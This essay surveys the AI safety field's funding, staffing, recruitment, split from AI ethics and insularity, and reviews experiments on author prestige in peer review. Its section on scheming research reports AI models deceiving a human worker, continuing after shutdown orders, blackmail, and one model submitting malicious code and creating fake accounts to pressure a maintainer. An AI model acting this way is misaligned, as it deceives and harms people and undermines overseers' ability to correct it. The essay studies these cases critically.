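Some government money goes through channels that academics recognise. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes AI Forge, run by the American research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The programme offers universities about $1.5 million a year for each project on understanding and controlling AI systems. The British institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, partly from AI companies and private donors.

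### People, money and applicants

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, up from 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures are based on intuitive guesses made after looking at each organisation's team page, staff profiles and publications.

One reader replied that DeepMind's safety team had at least ten more people than the author estimated. Another noticed that the author had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current technical figure might be 50 to 100 per cent too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 researchers. But part of the increase came from a change of method. The policy figure may be too high because it includes the AI Now Institute, which focuses mainly on the power of technology companies and the harm AI already does.

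About 130 of the technical researchers, roughly a fifth, are in groups that clearly belong to universities, going by the names on the list. Most of the others work for companies, non-profits or the British government. Two of the oldest groups no longer do technical research. Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in 2024, and MIRI's technical work ended the same year, according to the list. MIRI now appears under advocacy, with about five staff.

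Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, keeps a public list of the main donors. On 1 November 2026 it gave these estimates, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
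| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

The 2026 total is about a thousand times MIRI's 2013 income, but it is probably too high. Some funders give to one another, so the list counts some money twice. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Its public records showed only about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026 by the autumn, although they leave out some large ones, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target.

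Even with these corrections, the field depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient, which gave nearly three quarters of the 2025 total. Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research instead of inviting applications. A grant from it doesn't mean that a panel of computer scientists has endorsed the project, though Coefficient's staff may choose well.

AI companies could soon become the field's main source of money. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy of all kinds. If they gave to AI safety on that scale, the budgets of the companies' critics would depend on the companies' share prices. Some funders have noticed the problem. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies, and Coefficient says that by default it donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity.

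Recruitment has changed as much as funding. The best-known training programme, MATS, places early-career researchers with mentors for a few months. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 group (MATS, 2026), and each group has about 120 places (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), an acceptance rate of between 5 and 6 per cent. Applications had grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

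Not all applicants become researchers, and some apply more than once. But according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*, 75 per cent of those who finished the programme before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. MATS also welcomes technical people with no machine learning experience. In 2009 the Singularity Institute offered some of its fellows only room and board. By late 2026 BlueDot Impact, another training organisation, was offering up to $200,000 to people changing careers.

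### Safety papers and ethics papers

AI safety still has no academic home of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias, fairness and accountability. They took 1,770 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. They could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and collected another 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers.

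This may matter less than it seems, because safety researchers can publish at the big general conferences. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers: 2,874 with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both.

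Referees at leading conferences have accepted thousands of papers on safety. Many of these probably have no connection with Yudkowsky's worry, since the count includes papers on robustness, which covers making a program cope with unfamiliar data, among other things. An engineer could work on robustness for years without an opinion on superintelligence.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who writes with whom. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined people on the same side. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

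It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. A link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both sides, but only once in the total. If there is one such link for every 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, the share on the same side is

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.83

The share would have been about 51 per cent if these authors had chosen their partners without regard to side, so the separation is real. But the arithmetic works only if every link counts as safety, ethics or a cross between them, and 51 per cent of the authors had used terms from both sides. Roytburg and Miller must have either left out those authors' links or assigned each of them to a side, but they do not explain which in their paper.

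They also argue that very few people connect the two communities. To test this, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of these chains. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific authors dominate any network of this sort.

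In another, more telling test, only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling. The gap is moderate, and the study does not compare it with the gap between other neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and translation, whose researchers also work mostly with others in their own field.

Some of the distance between AI ethics and AI safety comes from hostility. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI thinking the two terms meant much the same, and found that the communities "despise each other". Many ethics researchers think talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers complain that demands for justice are hard to turn into engineering instructions.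 Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups worry about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance.

### What AI researchers know about safety

Severin Field wanted to know whether experts who dismiss AI risk had met the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds were academics and about 9 per cent were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four terms:

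| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the technical name for the self-protection and resource-gathering that Russell warned about. According to the survey's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

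Respondents were least familiar with Yudkowsky's term, but the ideas had spread more widely than the vocabulary. Although most didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Seventy-seven per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43 per cent also thought people generally overstated them.

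Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The links were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

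Field's experiment also counts against his explanation. He gave each person one of four short texts, including one by Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe, then asked the same questions again, and opinions barely changed. Ignorance of the basic argument therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle, although only 87 people reached this stage and a few minutes' reading can teach only a little about the subject.

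The sample has other problems. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that paid for the study. Experts also often know little outside their speciality. In the same survey, 41 per cent of respondents had little or no knowledge of Markov random fields, a standard tool in statistics and machine learning.

### How closed is the community?

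Ahmed and colleagues argue in a 2024 ethnography that AI safety has its own way of producing knowledge, which also brings in new members. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where several of them worked, lists the four activities they studied: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, find a forum, take career advice from people who use it, then get a grant to write a paper that the forum will discuss. As members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, their views reach people who have never heard of the forum.

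This is a fair account of how the field recruited, but it doesn't show that the forum's conclusions are false. Hinton and Bengio reached similar conclusions after long careers elsewhere. The critics also don't regard ordinary computer science as neutral. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the introduction to the journal issue containing the ethnography argues that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what people can say in mainstream publications.

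Transformer makes a more practical complaint, that researchers, funders and company staff share offices, homes and relationships in a handful of buildings around San Francisco Bay and in London. Membership of the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion happens, requires the trust of existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient, which illustrates how hard it is to be independent of this group.

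Mechanistic interpretability tries to discover what the parts of an AI model are doing. Natural language processing researchers have complained that newcomers to the field ignore the usual conferences and waste work rediscovering existing methods. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at those conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference papers, and were too busy.

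Academics kept away partly because, according to Krueger, most of them thought alignment "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to that of people being recruited to a religion. She also called the subject a "super, super hot topic" among students, so the suspicion has evidently not deterred them.

The best argument for keeping AI safety research within a closed circle is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time companies may have released better models. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, a late finding may be useless. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. So many tired reviewers use chatbots to do their reviews that one major conference has added a long condemnation of the practice to its rules. Most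 machine learning researchers, whatever their subject, now post their papers online before peer review.

Universities also cannot afford to train the largest models, and the companies that train them don't let outsiders inspect the best ones. A safety researcher who wants to study these models may have to join a company or a group like METR. But companies impose their own restrictions. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing.

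The need for speed justifies posting a paper before review. It is a much weaker reason for never submitting the paper, since researchers lose little by sending it to a conference after people have read it. It also doesn't excuse a failure to look up earlier work, since a literature search usually saves time. The groups that advise governments have the most to gain from outside review, because officials can't check the experiments themselves.

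### "Scheming" and the apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the field's methods. All twelve authors were at the UK AI Security Institute. They examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child and recorded her most impressive moments. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim, but he filmed the sessions and counted everything. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, who mostly repeated signs until somebody gave him food. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his findings.

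Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has the same weaknesses: anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory, and language that attributes intentions to machines. The language model GPT-4 had a researcher's help in the famous story where it hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did, which might only show that they follow instructions.

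Their best example concerns conflicting orders. If an experimenter tells a model to finish its task at all costs and then to shut down, it will sometimes carry on, and people report that AI resists being switched off. If the experimenter instead told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, it might waver in the same way, but nobody would be alarmed. An experiment needs the dessert version as a control before it can support any claim about self-preservation.

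They also wrote that a small set of overlapping authors from "a tight-knit community" had produced most of these papers, and that, as far as they could tell, none of the main ones had been formally peer reviewed. They added that some of the work was good and that they took the danger seriously.

Researchers can defend using an isolated example to test a claim that something never happens. DeHaven needed only a few survivors to refute the belief that long falls always kill, and one well-documented case of blackmail can refute a claim that a model always behaves properly. That case does not show how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, which is what most readers want to know. The objection to words like "pretend" is weaker. A model that is only playing the part of a blackmailer can still send the email, and deception is hard to define without saying what one party wants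 the other to believe.

Evidence has also accumulated since the paper came out in July 2025. In October 2026 the same institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a security test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

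This is the sort of comparison critics had asked for, and it weakens the explanation that models misbehave only because they treat the situation as fiction. It is less clear that the model was scheming, since it was pursuing the task the testers had set. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also included more statements that they were being tested.

The dispute is a good sign for the field's standing. Summerfield and colleagues recommended control groups and clearer hypotheses, which is how scientists usually treat colleagues whose question they accept. By contrast, the Edinburgh anatomists wanted phrenologists out of their lecture halls, and the cryobiologists gave themselves the power to expel anyone who froze the dead.

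### Yudkowsky's reputation now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what goals a superintelligent system would have. They want governments to agree to stop anyone from building one. The book became a bestseller, and the economist Ben Bernanke, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the physicist Max Tegmark endorsed it.

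Reviewers were divided. David Shariatmadari took the argument seriously in *The Guardian*, while Jacob Aron in *New Scientist* thought it had fatal flaws. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared the book to a Scientology manual. His comparison is about the kind of people who would write such a book, and resembles the suspicion of religious recruitment that Saphra described. But newspaper reviews are poor evidence of what computer scientists think, and the book was written for the public.

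Some of the most useful criticism came from within the movement. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, objected to the book's comparison of AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people invented contraception. The authors expect training to miss its target in a similar way. MacAskill replied that evolution was not trying to make people care about having descendants in a modern world, whereas developers can test a model in unfamiliar situations and retrain it when it behaves badly.

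Being able to test and correct a model is a real difference, but it helps only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Bostrom warned that it might not, a possibility he called the treacherous turn. MacAskill also thought the argument relied too much on a sudden leap in ability, which would leave no time for such corrections. These points can all be assessed without considering Yudkowsky's education.

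Other critics attack the field over its origins. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. The next month Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias, wrote in *Wired* that effective altruism was pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build superintelligent machines to a group of ideologies, including rationalism and effective altruism, that they connect with eugenics. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 criticized a news story about an "extinction-level" threat for spreading hype and distracting readers from harm already being done.

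A movement's history can justify checking its claims carefully, and its donors' interests justify wanting other sources of money, but neither is evidence of whether an AI system will resist being switched off. The argument from origins has also become harder to make since 2023, because Hinton and Bengio did not come from either movement. It still applies to some extent to grantmakers, many of whom did.

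Yudkowsky is now one of those people. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers say his essays and his Harry Potter story led them to enter the field. In 2026 Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making scheme, chose him and Soares as two of its fifteen evaluators, who advise donors and do not need a degree. Its first round was expected to give away about $45 million. Coefficient has promised $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is setting up.

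## Experiments on how an author's reputation affects judgment

In the historical cases, the argument usually changed when its author did, as when Bostrom restated Yudkowsky's case more clearly. Experimenters can separate the two by showing people the same article or proposal under different names, or by hiding the author's name from some readers.

Many of these studies start from the sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 argument that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, quote Merton's story about the Nobel Prize-winning British physicist Lord Rayleigh. A committee rejected a manuscript that was missing Rayleigh's name, taking its author for a "paradoxer",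 or crank. When the committee learned who the author was, it decided the paper had merits after all.

### One finance paper under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran an experiment based on the Rayleigh story. Two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career research associate at the same university and had 42 citations. They had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

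The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Among those who replied, 38.5 per cent accepted if the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent if it named no author, and 28.5 per cent if it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

People who agree to review a Nobel laureate may differ from those who agree to review a stranger. The main comparison therefore uses only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named nobody. They then received the manuscript with one name on it or none:

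| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points compared with no name, and Inoua's raised it by about 17. Reviewers also gave the version with Smith's name higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could see the figures and tables for themselves, so the higher marks look like a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to judgments of everything the person does.

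The experiment used a single paper, and reviewers who saw no author's name were almost evenly split on whether to reject it, which left a lot of room for a name to affect the decision. The effect would probably have been smaller for an obviously excellent or terrible paper. Under normal conditions, Smith's advantage remained, but the penalty for Inoua was less certain. Reviewers who had accepted an invitation with Inoua's name on it judged the paper more kindly, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name.

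### Famous authors at a computer science conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, studied 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. One group saw the authors' names and institutions (single-blind review, because only the reviewers are anonymous), and the other did not (double-blind review). The organisers assigned two reviewers from each group to every paper.

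The team used the double-blind scores to estimate each paper's quality. They then checked whether names affected the single-blind reviewers' verdicts on papers of similar quality. A famous author, meaning someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall, multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63. A top university multiplied them by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. For a paper of average quality with no such advantages, the odds were about 0.16, or a 14 per cent chance. Adding a famous author gives

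0.16 × 1.63 ≈ 0.26

which is a 21 per cent chance. The true multiplier for fame could plausibly be anything from 1.05 to 2.5. The team found no statistically significant effect of the authors' gender.

These figures may overstate the bias. Two double-blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (their scores had a correlation of 0.38), so the estimate of quality was rough. If famous authors' papers were better in ways the estimate missed, single-blind reviewers may have given them higher scores because of their quality, not the name. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same paper throughout. The figures could also understate the bias, because reviewers often recognise senior authors even without their names, as *Prestige over merit* (2025) points out.

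### Replications and weaker results

Other experiments have mostly found an effect in the same direction. In 2016 Kanu Okike and colleagues sent reviewers a mock paper on orthopaedic surgery. The reviewers were more likely to recommend it when it carried distinguished authors' names than when it was anonymous, according to Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*. A three-year randomised trial by the British Ecological Society also found less bias when authors' identities were hidden, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial*.

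More recent results are mixed. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess 530 conference submissions both with and without authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. But only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because reviewers are inconsistent under either one. An unknown author could therefore easily blame prejudice for a rejection that was due to chance.

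*Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a study of a computer science conference that switched to double-blind review. The change reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers disagreed more about the same paper when they could not see the authors' names. Perhaps some of their earlier agreement came from seeing the same names.

Even when reviewers can't see names, bias may also remain in a later decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examines ICLR, a large machine learning conference with double-blind review. When the organisers made the final decision, papers from prestigious institutions did better than others with the same scores. The study found no reliable prestige gap in the scores. Papers with equal scores may differ in quality, however, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

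*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* is the study closest to the situation of outsiders. It covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences. People who had not published at a conference before wrote a smaller share of its papers if its reviewers could see authors' names. But each conference chose its own system, and those that kept names visible may have been less welcoming to newcomers in other ways.

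### Names and attention in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a volunteer body that writes the rules computers follow to communicate over the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and IETF staff announce each one by email. Between 2000 and 2003, the staff often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al.", mainly when they were busy just before a meeting. The replacements had little to do with who the authors were, so Simcoe and Waguespack could treat them almost as an experiment. They counted an author as high-status if that person had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job rather like editing a journal.

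The IETF published about 7 per cent of the 3,719 drafts that people had submitted on their own initiative. Having a chair among the authors raised a draft's chance of publication by about 10 percentage points, but 6.6 of those points disappeared when "et al." hid the chair's name. Simcoe and Waguespack reached the 6.6 figure after subtracting the fall they saw when "et al." hid only ordinary authors, because drafts that arrived in the rush before a meeting might have done badly anyway. The name therefore accounted for about two thirds of the chairs' advantage. The published version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, raised this estimate to as much as three quarters.

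The effect is surprisingly large, given that anybody who opened a draft could see all the names on its front page. But few people can have opened every draft, because the IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each. When "et al." hid a chair's name, fewer mailing lists discussed the draft. Hiding names made no difference to the working groups' own drafts, which members already considered important. The IETF published nearly half of those.

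This supports Tost's idea that people mostly judge legitimacy passively, using whatever cues they have. Attention also helps authors improve a draft, so a famous author's work may end up better partly because more people commented on it. But the main estimate depends on only 127 drafts in which a chair's name was hidden. When Simcoe and Waguespack took authors' earlier IETF publications into account, hiding a chair's name no longer mattered but hiding a well-published author's name did, so readers may have been responding more to people's publication records than to their rank.

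### Newcomers after a star scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

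After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years the increase had made up for the fall. The increase was largest among the most cited papers, with the number in the top 1 per cent rising by about 38 per cent. Most of the additional authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, although they were not new to science.

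The stars had rarely been able to shut these people out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal medical grants, and another three edited journals. Entry by outsiders increased more after the death of an especially eminent star, by about 13 per cent for stars with above-average citations and 4 per cent for the others, which suggests that outsiders had stayed away by choice. If so, rejection letters don't show all the harm done by low standing, because some people decide not to try.

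The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they were shifting effort from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results outside the life sciences. They could identify only authors who taught at American medical schools or held federal medical grants, so the study could not have identified an amateur like Callendar.

### The distance from these studies to outsider founders

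None of these studies tested a founder without any credentials. Inoua had a university post, most active IETF participants were engineers or computer scientists, and the newcomers in the life sciences were mainly established researchers. Lacking a degree might hurt a founder more than having an unfamiliar name, but nobody has measured this. Gates received a suggestion to repeat the survey of AI safety essays with the authors' names swapped, but nobody seems to have done it.

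The experiments also did not involve warnings of catastrophe. Wrongly rejecting a finance paper does little harm, but ignoring a true warning may do a great deal. Experts might therefore examine a stranger's warning more carefully than a stranger's finance paper, or less carefully if they have heard many false alarms.

Most of the studies measured a single decision, and even Azoulay and colleagues followed subfields for only about ten years after a death, half as long as most meteorologists went on doubting Callendar. *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of the evidence, notes that small biases can accumulate into large disparities. Suppose that an unknown researcher has three quarters of a famous one's chance at each of four stages, such as publication, a first grant, a permanent post and a second grant. The chance of passing all four is then

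0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

or about a third of the famous researcher's. Nobody has followed people for long enough to find out whether this happens, or whether good results gradually make up for an unknown name.

### When it is reasonable to trust a name

Judging a claim partly by its author's record can be rational. Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

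Suppose that a paper reports a measurement supporting a surprising claim. A reader thinks there was an 80 per cent chance of getting this measurement if the claim is true, and a 20 per cent chance, through error or luck, if it is false. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds by four. Before reading the paper, the reader would give the claim a 50 per cent chance if it came from a respected specialist (odds of 1) and 10 per cent if it came from a stranger (odds of 1/9). After reading it:

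Specialist: 1 × 4 = 4, or 80 per cent

Stranger: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or about 31 per cent

The reader gave the evidence the same weight in both cases, but now believes the specialist and doubts the stranger. Two independent replications of the same strength would multiply the odds by another 16, raising the reader's confidence to about 98 per cent in the specialist's claim and 88 per cent in the stranger's.

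This is fair only if specialists' claims are true that much more often. Simcoe and Waguespack looked for evidence of this at the IETF. If reviewers had been too lenient with chairs, the chairs' published documents should have been worse on average and cited less. Patents cited chairs' documents about as often as other authors' documents, and later IETF documents cited the chairs' more often. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that the names did carry information about quality, although one of their comparisons using academic journals suggested the opposite.

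A name should also count for less once the reader has examined the work, and Huber and colleagues' reviewers had the whole manuscript. Readers can also mistakenly count the same fact twice. If journals reject a stranger's papers partly because the name is unfamiliar, the resulting short publication list is poor evidence against the next paper. Missing endorsements, which Karnofsky once counted against the Singularity Institute, are likewise poor evidence if the experts have never looked at the argument.

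Replications bring the two beliefs close together, but a laboratory with time for only one will usually test the claim it thinks is 80 per cent likely to be true, so its belief in the stranger's claim will stay at 31 per cent.
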